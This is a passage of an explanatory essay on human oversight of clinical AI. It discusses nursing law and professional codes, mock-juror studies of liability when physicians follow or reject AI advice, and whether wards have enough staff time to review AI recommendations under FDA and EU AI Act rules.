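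The governor supported the bill's aims and asked legislators to return to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). For now, a Californian nurse's employer will have a duty to let her use her judgement when she dismisses an alert. If her manager punishes her for dismissing it, she will have to rely on other employment laws.

*Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (Nodell, 2026) describes a new Washington state law that reserves "nurse" and similar titles for licensed humans and bars chatbots and hospital robots from using them. The law could reduce patients' unearned trust in these systems, but it does not help a nurse who disagrees with the software.

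### What nursing codes expect

Professional codes mostly address the individual nurse. The International Council of Nurses mentions care robots in its 2021 code of ethics. Nurses are to ensure that care remains centred on the person and that such devices support human relationships without replacing them. The American Nurses Association, in its 2022 position statement on AI, treats the technology as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill. Its 2015 code, which it has since revised, held nurses accountable for their practice even when a system or technology failed.

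Britain's Nursing and Midwifery Council, which can remove nurses from its register, has no separate rule for AI in the 2018 edition of its Code, but the Code's general duties still apply. Nurses must recognise signs that a patient is getting worse, whether or not an alert sounds. They must also tell someone in authority if problems at work may prevent them from meeting the Code. Nurses who receive more alerts than they can check should therefore report the problem, which also leaves a record that their managers knew.

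These codes give a caregiver a professional reason to refuse an unsafe instruction, but they cannot provide more staff or a better robot. A hospital could also cite them against her after an accident that the hospital itself had made likely, which would strengthen the moral crumple zone described earlier.

In its 2020 opinion, the German Ethics Council held that robots may complement human care but should not replace personal relationships. It also said that institutions should not use them against the will of the people receiving or giving care, or merely to increase efficiency. The opinion has no legal force, but it would be hard to reconcile with a nursing home's decision to buy a lifting robot and then double the number of residents per carer.

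### How mock jurors judge clinicians

After an injury, a court usually asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have turned to mock jurors, who read an invented case and judge it.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the physician's decision harmed the patient. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not judge physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care more favourably than those who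 followed it.

Physicians in this experiment were therefore legally safest when they gave standard treatment and the software agreed. The result gives them little legal reason to resist advice just because it is unusual. It is also bad for patients who need unusual treatment that the software has missed, because a doctor who notices the need takes a greater legal risk by providing that treatment.

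In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 participants judged cases of missed diagnosis. In one version, a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed and the patient sued. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, about 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when AI had flagged it. That last figure fell to about 49% when participants also learned how often the AI's flags were false alarms.

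A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to act on every flag, even those she believed were false, and more patients would then have further scans they did not need. The overall strength of this incentive is unclear, because the experiment does not show how jurors would judge her for harm from an unnecessary test. It does suggest that a hospital should know its own false-alarm rate, because a jury may judge a nurse who ignored a warning differently if it also hears that six out of seven such warnings are false.

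Both experiments concerned physicians. The participants read short summaries and decided alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. In many countries, judges decide such claims without a jury. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive will also give patients a clearer claim against makers. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, including software, and requires patients to prove a defect but not negligence.

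### Whether a ward has time to oversee

Suppose a nurse receives 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and needs three minutes to review the basis of each. Reviewing them all takes two hours. For six nurses, that comes to 12 hours, or one extra nurse on every shift. If a nurse can spare only half an hour, she can review ten. If four of the 40 are wrong and she chooses at random, she will review one of the four on average.

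American regulation does not solve this problem. In several examples of software that can avoid device rules, the FDA assumes a clinician who "is expected to have sufficient time". Because this describes the developer's intended user, the software keeps its status even after a hospital cuts its night staff and the remaining clinicians may no longer have that time.

In Europe, the "necessary support" in Article 26 could be read as including time, but the article sets no staffing ratio and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The duty to follow the maker's instructions may be more useful. If those instructions listed three minutes as the time needed to review a recommendation, a hospital that allowed thirty seconds could hardly claim to have followed them. Makers have a commercial reason to leave out such a figure, because it would reveal the cost of using the product safely.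 No authority has yet had occasion to insist on one.

Article 14 also allows oversight to vary with the risk. If eight of the 40 recommendations the nurse receives concern dangerous drugs, she can review those in 24 minutes, within the half hour she has. The hospital could check a sample of the other 32 later. It should not ask her to sign for those 32, because the record would then show oversight that never took place.
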